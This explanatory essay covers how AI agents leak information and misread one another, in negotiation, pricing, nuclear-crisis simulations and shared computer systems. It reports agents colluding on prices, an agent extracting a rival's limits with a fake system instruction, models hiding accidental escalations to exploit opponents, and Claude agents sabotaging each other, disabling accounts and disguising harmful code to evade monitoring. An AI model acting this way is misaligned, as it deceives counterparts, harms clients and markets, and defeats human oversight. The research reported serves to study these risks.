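Suppose a seller asks 100 for a used bicycle, then comes down to 90, 85 and 82.5. Each concession is half the size of the last, so if the pattern continues, the remaining concessions will add up to another 2.5 and the seller will stop at 80. In general, if the last concession was d and each one is r times the one before, the price is heading for

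last offer − d × r / (1 − r)

which here is 82.5 − 2.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 80. A patient buyer can now bid 80 and wait. The seller never mentioned that figure, and made each offer only to get a good price.

Economists call the worst price a party would accept its reservation price. It is part of the party's type, and designers of negotiating agents treat it that way. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for buying agents, instructs the buyer to infer the other side's hidden type from its price moves and language.

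The inference works only if the concessions depend on the limit. A seller who would accept 70 could make the same four offers to convince the buyer that its limit is 80. If an agent follows a fixed formula, its limit is easier to infer.

In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. Encryption can hide the budget but not the offers. Applying the formula above, with the sign reversed because a buyer's offers rise, gives an estimate of about $3,017 for her limit.

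Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which the buyer's offers rose towards the full budget along a set curve. Three machine-learning programs trained on past negotiations estimated the budget in new ones. Their estimates were off by no more than 5% of the width of the range of possible budgets 82 to 83% of the time, whereas always guessing the middle of the range would have been that close about 10% of the time. When Rani added random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, the programs' accuracy fell to between 33 and 40%.

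The programs had learned from offers without noise, so an observer used to the noise would probably do better. The noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97% to 90% and made negotiations take about 1.4 times as long. Rani reports no loss in deal quality, but the measure was the agreed price divided by the buyer's budget, so a buyer who paid her entire budget would get a perfect score.

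### Bargaining in words

Agents that negotiate in ordinary language have more ways to reveal information or give the wrong impression. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained some early negotiating agents on 5,808 conversations between people. In each one, two players had to divide books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them, and neither could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

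The basic agent imitated people. A stronger version practised against a fixed copy of the imitator. Before each message, it also drafted ten candidate messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the best average score.

This stronger agent sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. This frustrated people, to whom the opening looked like an acceptance that the agent immediately took back. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from the human conversations that messages starting this way usually came at the end of a negotiation, when partners rarely kept haggling. In its simulations, starting with "Deal" therefore made an offer more likely to succeed.

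The agent also asked for items that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up as if making a sacrifice. Lewis and colleagues call this deception. The agent chose its messages partly for their effect on the partner's simulated replies, so its show of interest counts as a signal by the biologists' standard. But its design included no separate representation of what the partner believed.

People were also less willing than its practice partner, the imitator, to give in to the stronger agent's stubbornness. It reached a deal in 94.4% of conversations with the imitator but only 57.2% with people, who often preferred to score zero. The basic agent reached a deal with people 76.5% of the time. In the deals they made with people, the stronger agent averaged 8.0 points out of 10 and the basic agent 6.2. Counting the failures, the stronger agent averaged 4.6 and the basic agent 4.7, so hard bargaining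 did not raise the stronger agent's average score.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested two ways for agents to communicate while negotiating. Agents could make proposals, which took effect if the other side accepted, and could send strings of symbols, which had no fixed meaning and were not binding. Selfish agents that could send only symbols achieved 75% of the best possible joint score, about the same as the 77% they achieved with no communication. With both symbols and proposals, they reached 87%. Agents rewarded for the joint score did learn to use the symbols, and reached 99% with symbols alone, up from 95% with no communication.

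This fits the theory of cheap talk, in which messages that have no direct consequences for the sender stop being informative once the two sides' interests differ enough. A proposal is more informative because the other side might accept it.

Language models start with a shared language, so they can leak information that Cao and colleagues' agents had no words for. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues describe a competition in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. One agent, Inject+Voss, sent a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening one to its best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". The trick helped Inject+Voss claim more value than any other agent. However,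 it ranked in the bottom 4% for how the agents it played against rated the experience.

An agent's manner could also reveal its instructions. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent whose author told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Agents with warmer instructions tended to do better. The agents' authors may also have differed in skill, so this correlation does not prove that making a given agent warmer would improve its results.

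### What one sentence costs

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) directly measured how much a leak costs the client. Agents negotiated refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated client against a scripted opponent. If an agent stated the worst terms its client would accept, the opponent offered exactly those terms and refused to move.

A careful agent that followed written rules obtained on average 70% of the best available gain over the client's limit. When Liu added one sentence that disclosed the limit and left the rest of the agent's strategy unchanged, the average gain fell to zero.

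The 17 language models that Liu tested disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. All but one disclosed the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than it. Google's Gemma-4-26B, which disclosed it least often among the larger models, still did so in a dispute over an internet bill. It asked for a credit of $165 and warned that the client would file a formal complaint if she got less than $145. The company settled at $145. The agent presumably mentioned that figure as a threat, but in doing so it also revealed the least the company had to pay.

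In another experiment with two of the models, Liu secretly added a sentence disclosing the model's limit to its first message. Among negotiations that ended in a deal with or without the added sentence, and in which the model had not otherwise disclosed its limit, the sentence reduced the model's share of the available gain by 30 to 32 percentage points. Stronger agents may disclose less, since all 17 models were open-weight with at most 120 billion parameters, and Liu turned extended reasoning off or down where possible.

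### Knowing a limit and using it

Liu's opponent exploited every disclosure, which real opponents often fail to do. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five recent language models haggle with copies of themselves over groceries. In each round, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the price halfway between the two.

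In some trials, only one side knew the other's reservation price. With all five models, the uninformed side took most of the gain, although economic theory generally predicts that the informed side will. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, the uninformed buyer got 70% of the available gain and the informed seller got 29%.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that uninformed agents made extreme opening offers, which went beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7% when both sides knew both limits. Suppose a buyer bids $1.25 for a bag of rice that the seller can't sell for less than $1.50. The buyer is only guessing, but the seller may take the bid as a sign that the buyer won't concede much. The buyer would then profit from a signal of toughness they didn't intend to send. The second explanation is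 that informed agents knew a deal was possible and settled for it instead of pressing their advantage.

When the researchers let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices, without messages, uninformed buyers kept about half of their advantage and uninformed sellers kept most of theirs. Overall, prices therefore accounted for more of the advantage than messages did. Both sides used the same model, so the pattern may differ when the buyer and seller use different models.

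An older test suggests that openly disclosing a price limit can matter less than it seems to. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Several models disclosed the seller's minimum early, against their instructions, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000. But these two settled at the same price when they could exchange only numbers, and models playing the buyer tended to open at $225,000 anyway, so what the sellers said can't fully explain the low prices.

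In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations and found that words affected who gained. When GPT-5-mini negotiated with a copy of itself, limiting it to numerical offers raised the buyer's share of the gain from 41.9% to 51.3%. With some of Google's Gemini models, the same change shifted results towards the seller. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average to reach a deal, where ideal negotiators would have taken 1.25, and each extra round gives the other side another offer to study.

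*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) helps explain why leaks do not always hurt the side that leaks information. Agents that were told what the other side wanted represented this accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered the other side what it valued without asking for enough in return.

This protection may not last, because developers can train agents to bargain harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. It got better prices, and its messages became less honest, though honesty was not part of the reward. After one form of training, sellers charged more on average than the goods were worth to the buyers, who accepted anyway.

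### Prices as invitations and threats

Rival sellers can learn from each other's prices without bargaining. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for an item, and 100 buyers per round choose the cheapest offer. If all three charge 15, they share the buyers and each earns about 167 per round. A seller who cuts its price to 14.99 gets every buyer and earns 499 that round, a gain of 332. But if the others respond by cutting to 11 and the first seller has to match them, each earns about 33 per round. The first seller then earns 133 less per round than it did at 15, so by the third round of retaliation it has lost more than it gained from the price cut.

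A public price can therefore look like an invitation or a threat, even if the seller intended neither. A seller that raises its price to 15 and leaves it there may seem to be inviting the others to follow. One that instantly matches every cut shows the others that cutting is pointless. A seller may also cut its price just to clear old stock, but rivals who don't know the reason may think a price war has begun.

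According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning programs, like Eschenbaum and colleagues' simulated firms, could reach high prices by themselves. But these programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them.

Language models can set prices without training in the particular market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish and colleagues, reports that language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

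Agents can also divide a market by specialising in different products, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they sold several products and chose how much of each to supply.

In research published in August 2026, Anthropic ran a similar experiment with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one of them proposed in the first round to "coordinate who covers which niches", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them.

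### Did they communicate or think alike?

Matching prices alone do not establish collusion. If every agent pays 10 and buyers always choose the cheapest offer, competition will also drive all their prices to just above 10. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion, which implies that the prices were well above what the agents paid, but it does not report them.

The agents could have reached even a high shared price without communicating. One agent may have posted 15 as an invitation, which the others accepted by matching it. Or each agent may have worked out that 15 was the best price and would have posted it whatever the others did. Copies of one model often reason alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new branch of a software project. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at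 the same moment.

Hiding the board would help to separate these explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents that copy each other match in 95% of rounds when they can see the board and 10% when they can't, while agents that merely think alike match in 90% of rounds either way. A researcher would then learn almost nothing from a match with the board visible, but a match with it hidden would be nine times as likely if the agents think alike as if they copy each other.

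Researchers could also show the agents a false price for one rival and see whether they follow it. Lowe and colleagues took the same approach with messages. This would reveal whether the board influenced the agents, but it would be harder to tell whether the first agent meant its price as an invitation. An agent might post 15 because it expects a copy of itself to recognize the invitation, in which case the communication depends on the agents thinking alike. Replacing some of them with a different company's model would show how strong that dependence is.

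### When an offer binds the person behind the agent

Agents have begun to close deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers told a Claude agent what they wanted to sell and for how much, and the agents made offers to each other and agreed on trades. If an agent offers a price that its user never wanted, the user may still have to honour it.

In English law and the many legal systems based on it, judges decide whether two parties have agreed by asking how each one's words and conduct would look to a reasonable person in the other's position. This is the objective test of agreement, and its classic statement comes from *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 dispute about a sale of oats. Under this test, a seller who unintentionally signals that he accepts an offer can't escape the obligation by proving that he meant to refuse.

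The test protects only observers who interpret the signal reasonably. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers had been discussing the price of hare skins by the piece, then mistakenly offered them by the pound, which cut the price to about a third. The judge decided that the buyer must have noticed the mistake, so he refused to enforce the deal.

A related rule, called apparent authority, covers people who exceed their instructions. Suppose a company privately tells an employee never to pay more than 100 for a part, and he agrees to pay 120. The supplier can hold the company to the deal if the company's own conduct, such as making him head of purchasing, gave her good reason to think he could agree to that price. The employee's own assurances that he has the authority are not enough.

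The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats computer programs as tools rather than as agents in the legal sense. But a company that invites customers to deal with its software gives them a similar reason to rely on it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) involved such reliance, though the tribunal did not decide it as a contract case. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It saw no reason why customers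 should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a harder problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), because there were programs on both sides. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether for times when the program could not see enough other orders. A fault on the exchange triggered the fallback, and the exchange's software bought ether for other customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

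Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken and B2C2 knew it. The programs could not know anything in the relevant sense, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. He had not written the program to exploit mistaken buyers, so the trades stood. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and he thought such a trader would have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

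The majority's approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the rule that produced a particular offer and the user may know little about how the model works. Mance's approach does not depend on what a programmer was thinking.

The 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, gives states a template for legislation on such cases. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Article 8 limits the other party's right to rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. The exception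 resembles the hare-skin case and would probably cover an agent that offered a car for one dollar. It would help the client in Liu's internet dispute much less, because $145 is a believable settlement.

Companies could also settle such questions in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this, but the European Law Institute had not approved them when they appeared in May 2026.

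### When matching prices break the law

A customer can often rely on how a company's conduct looks, but courts in competition cases usually want evidence of what caused it. European Union law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices. It also prohibits concerted practices, in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, even without an agreement. Companies may still observe and adapt intelligently to their rivals' conduct.

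In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, which concerned producers that announced similar prices at similar times, the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. It also held that announcing prices to customers was not in itself an infringement. Companies whose agents matched prices on a public board could therefore argue that the agents ran on the same model and reached the same price independently. They would find it much harder to defend agents that had used a private channel to agree on minimum prices.

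A company may be at risk even if it never replies to an invitation to collude. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they had, for example, publicly distanced themselves from it. Sending the message was not enough by itself to prove that they knew about it. If a company's pricing agent reads such a message and no employee does, it is unclear whether the company should count as having known.

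American courts also require more than parallel conduct. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests in Las Vegas challenged several hotels' licences for the same pricing software. A federal appeals court held that the licences did not themselves restrain competition. By then, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other.

Authorities have paid more attention to what goes into shared software. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would stop the software from using competing landlords' current private data to set rents. This would close a channel much like the private one in Anthropic's experiment, but landlords could still see each other's advertised rents.

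A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anti-competitive agreement. It also makes such cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A company could still argue that its agent had merely reasoned like everyone else's, but that possibility alone would no longer get the case dismissed at the outset.

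## What happens when an accidental escalation looks deliberate?

Sellers can mistake a rival's clearance sale for a price war, and states face a more dangerous version of this problem, called the security dilemma. A state that fears its neighbour moves troops to the border. The neighbour can't be sure the troops are there only for defence, since troops that can defend a border can usually cross it too. It moves up troops of its own, which gives the first state more reason to be afraid.

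The political scientist Robert Jervis called this pattern a spiral. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) credits Jervis's 1976 book on misperception with showing how leaders' biased readings of each other can create hostility even when neither side was hostile at first.

Some invented numbers show when a spiral grows. Suppose each state answers the other's last step with one half as large if it thinks the step was defensive, and one and a half times as large if it thinks the step was hostile. If it puts the probability of hostility at P and averages the two, its reply is

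0.5 × (1 − P) + 1.5 × P = 0.5 + P

times the size of the step it is answering. With P at 0.3, each reply is 0.8 times the last and the crisis fades. With P at 0.7, each reply is 1.2 times the last, and the tenth is about six times the size of the original step. That step could have been an accident, and each reply gives the other side a reason to raise P.

Assuming the other side means no harm is also risky. Jervis contrasted the spiral with cases like the 1930s, when the other side really was aggressive and concessions encouraged more aggression.

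Escalation can also build without any misreading. In a 2025 essay, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) imagines two states that use AI agents to attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks get through, and the defending agent might learn that active defence works better than passive defence. The two agents could keep escalating in response to each other even though both would be right about what works.

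### A nuclear crisis with built-in accidents

Payne tested how language models handle accidents by having them lead two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In the other nine, the models were told only that the game would stop after 40 turns.

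Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a signal, which was its stated intention, and an action, which could be different. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each one a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over. Whichever side took the harsher action gained territory.

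Any action at level 125 or above, where level 125 is a state announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons, carried a risk of accident. The risk was 5, 10 or 15%, depending on whether the assessed danger of miscalculation was low, medium or high. An accident replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps harsher. The simulation reported the accident to the model that chose the action, but showed its opponent only the harsher action.

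A single step could be the difference between threatening to use a nuclear weapon and using one.

| Chosen action | One step harsher | Three steps harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125) | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | Threaten the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons (350) |
| Threaten the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons (350) | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target (450) | Multiple tactical nuclear strikes (725) |
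| Multiple tactical nuclear strikes (725) | Threaten major cities (850) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86%). There were 46 in total, or about one in every 14 moves.

### How the models read the accidents

The models recognised that their accidents would affect what opponents thought of them. After one accident, Claude's private reasoning raised the possibility that the accident had exposed how reluctant Claude was to escalate on purpose. GPT-5.2 saw one of its accidents as an opportunity because its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini, playing a copy of itself, reasoned that its accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and planned to use that impression to secure its gains. In another case, Claude noted that an accident could give cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because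 the opponent might take both as parts of one strategy.

The simulation prompted models to consider revealing their accidents, and they could have done so in their public statements, but none ever told its opponent that an action had been unintended. Payne suggests that the models may have thought ambiguity served their interests, or may have been limited in how they communicated. The private remarks he quotes mostly support the first explanation.

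An accident was an unintended signal because the model had chosen a different action. But if Gemini then kept quiet so that its opponent would go on thinking it reckless, it intended that belief, at least by Ward and colleagues' definition. An honest explanation might still have failed without a hard-to-fake signal to back it up, because Gemini could have said the same thing after a deliberate escalation. Governments sometimes prepare for this problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving AI-enabled systems, building on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

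According to Payne, the models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. He gives two examples, both accidents by Claude. After the first, GPT-5.2 described Claude as consistently inclined to escalate and unreliable in its signals. After the second, Gemini noted that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns, and concluded that Claude would do so to avoid looking weak. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances.

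Two quotations are weak evidence about 46 accidents, and Gemini's conclusion may well have been right. Even if all five of those turns carried the maximum 15% risk, the chance of four or more accidents would be only about 0.2%, so Claude must have exceeded some of those signals on purpose. It also exceeded its signals in 60 to 70% of its actions above a value of 200.

A single overshoot is harder to interpret. Payne's figures imply that the models went at least 50 points beyond their signals in roughly 105 of about 650 moves. Accidents would explain at most 44% of these overshoots, even if every accident had produced one. An opponent that took such an overshoot as deliberate would therefore have been right more often than not, but it should not have been certain.

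The simulation also pushed opponents towards the hostile reading. It showed each model its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, and kept the worst nuclear overshoots in view for longer. Payne gives the heading for these as "Betrayal Memory (significant past deceptions)". The simulation added entries to this list based only on the gap between signal and action, so a large enough accident would appear there as a deception. To suspect an accident, an opponent had to doubt its own briefing, though any model that had already had an accident at least knew that they happened.

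Payne's paper itself sometimes describes an accident as a choice. GPT-5.2 twice reached strategic nuclear war, both times on the final turn of a game against Gemini. In the main text, Payne explains that GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and that accidents raised both to 1,000. Yet in four of the paper's notes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war.

The paper also presents the first of these games as an example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signalled 725, and the paper records its action as 1,000. But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, so the accident caused the whole gap. Gemini would have been surprised even without the accident, because it had predicted a conventional attack. Payne had a complete record of what each model had chosen, which no real opponent would have, yet the paper still presents some accidents as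 decisions.

### Did the accidents cause spirals?

It is hard to tell how much the accidents contributed to escalation, because every game allowed them and the models escalated readily without them. After a nuclear-level action, the other side stepped back only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. When neither side will concede anything, an accident is difficult to undo even if both sides regret it.

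The same crisis could go very differently depending on which models were playing. In a scenario where allies were watching for signs of weakness, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond 125. Claude and Gemini reached 850 in the same scenario, and their game ended after 16 turns. In terms of the earlier formula, GPT-5.2 gave small replies, while Claude and Gemini gave large ones.

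Recognising an escalation spiral did not reliably stop it. In one game against Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude described the danger of a spiral just as clearly, then ordered several nuclear strikes because it thought backing down would encourage its rivals.

Restraint also led to losses. GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against the other models without deadlines. Its opponents predicted that it would hold back, so they escalated. A model that treated every escalation as a possible accident might have avoided some spirals, but in this simulation it would probably have lost territory to opponents that escalated deliberately.

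Six games per pair is too few to establish much about any one pairing, and all three companies have since released stronger models. The designer added accidents at random, and they only made actions harsher, so no model had to decide whether an unexpected retreat was a mistake.

Researchers could rerun the same games without accidents to see how much escalation the accidents cause. They could also ask each model, after an overshoot, to estimate the probability that it was an accident. The game's designer knows the true probability, so the difference between the two would measure the misreading.

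### Studies that measure only aggression

To detect a misreading, a study has to establish what one side meant by an action and what the other side took it to mean. But most research on AI in military crises records only how far each side escalated.

An older wargame with human players comes closer than most to this situation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes a game in which the players had autonomous military systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve.

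Speed can cause escalation even when all sides understand each other, because it leaves people no time to step in. The wargame is therefore better evidence about loss of control than about misreading. RAND also expected machines to be worse at understanding the human signals used in deterrence, especially attempts to de-escalate, but this was a prediction based on an exploratory study.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early test of language models in this role. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an invented nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. All five models tested tended to escalate, often suddenly and with no clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers scored each action by its severity, so an attack got the same score whether the nation had misread its neighbour or wanted the neighbour's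 land.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed that simple changes could make a model much less aggressive in this game. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
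| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Private reflection on balancing goals against unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Private reflection on de-escalation | 57% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a high temperature, a nation may occasionally do something harsh by chance, and the other nations may respond as if it were deliberate. These actions are much like Payne's accidents, except that they come from the model's own randomness instead of being added to the game. Lowering the temperature could reduce escalation by removing the chance actions, the responses to them, or both, but Elbaum and Panter measured only total escalation.

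The summary of research, which warned that adversaries might misinterpret actions, had the smallest effect. This is weak evidence that models gain little from knowing about misreadings, because the summary only gave advice, while the other two prompts made the model write out its thoughts before acting. The most effective prompt also told it which outcome to think about. A fairer test would ask the model to write down how each neighbour was likely to interpret its planned action, then check whether it was right.

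More recent studies have tested stronger models, but without opponents that could misread them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in a crisis. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. The average rate of threats and use combined was 31% when the state was North Korea and about 10% when it was the United States. Every model chose to use the weapons less than 2% of the time.

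*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of a game in which one side has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, in which coercive framing raised the share of escalatory actions from 10.7% to 28.6%. All three studies are about what makes a model aggressive.

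Jensen and colleagues asked every question in the benchmark five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in one run out of five and a government followed that advice, the other side would try to work out the strategy behind the threat, even though the same model would have advised something milder four times out of five.

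### Are automated threats more believable?

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a leader can make such a threat more credible by handing the decision to a computer. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system commits a leader to the threat in the same way.

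They tested this with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order.

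In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, the estimated chance of a Russian nuclear attack was 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%.

A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences saying who would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz report in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automation still made the public over 13 points more likely to expect an attack. But *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the research, reports that the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

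The third experiment involved 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom saw both versions. They were nine points more likely to support backing down from an automated threat, although on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, which made some of them more cautious. That is plausible, but the public and the politicians responded differently enough that the overall effect is best treated as modest.

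Unlike the studies of aggression, these experiments test how people interpret a threat. But they don't test misreading, because participants knew that the threat was deliberate and that the system was switched on. A real government would have to work out both, and its rival might be bluffing.

A state could also automate its weapons for defensive reasons and send the same signal by accident. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system was meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Once activated, it checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then for a working link to the leadership. If it found signs of an explosion but no working link, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch. If people do find automated threats more credible, a system like this could make a state's other threats more frightening, even if the state wanted only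 to survive an attack. Its rivals might then automate their own weapons, in another case of the security dilemma.

Automation also removes the people who might recognise an accident. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer had made a mistake and did not report the warning to his superiors. The automated system in the British experiments had no officer to question such a warning and would have launched.

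## Why did software agents with clashing tasks treat each other as hostile?

Agents that share a computer system can get into a spiral much like the one between rival states. Anthropic had noticed such behaviour in real use of its models, and in August 2026 it published an experiment based on it. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own machine and access to a fourth, which ran the server side of an application written in Python. Anthropic told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. It didn't tell them about each other, and let them work for four hours.

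Only one version could end up as the real one, so the agents got in each other's way. The Rust agent, for example, might install its version and then find a TypeScript version running in its place, with nothing in its instructions to explain why. Every model Anthropic tested soon took such changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the other agents while protecting its own work.

The sabotage grew more aggressive as the conflict went on. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' software, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Claude Opus 4.6 planned to label its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. The conflict had begun with signals the agents did not intend to send, but they meant these disguises to mislead any person or program that checked.

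### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them by outcome. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to settle it. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

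The 98% figure measures how the runs ended, and the agents often behaved worse before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. On a real company's servers, an hour of lockouts could do damage that a later truce would not undo. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly.

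Many truces began when the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They wrote apologies in shared files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In one note, Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly. Removing the harmful code is more convincing than an apology alone because the agent gives up a means of attacking the others.

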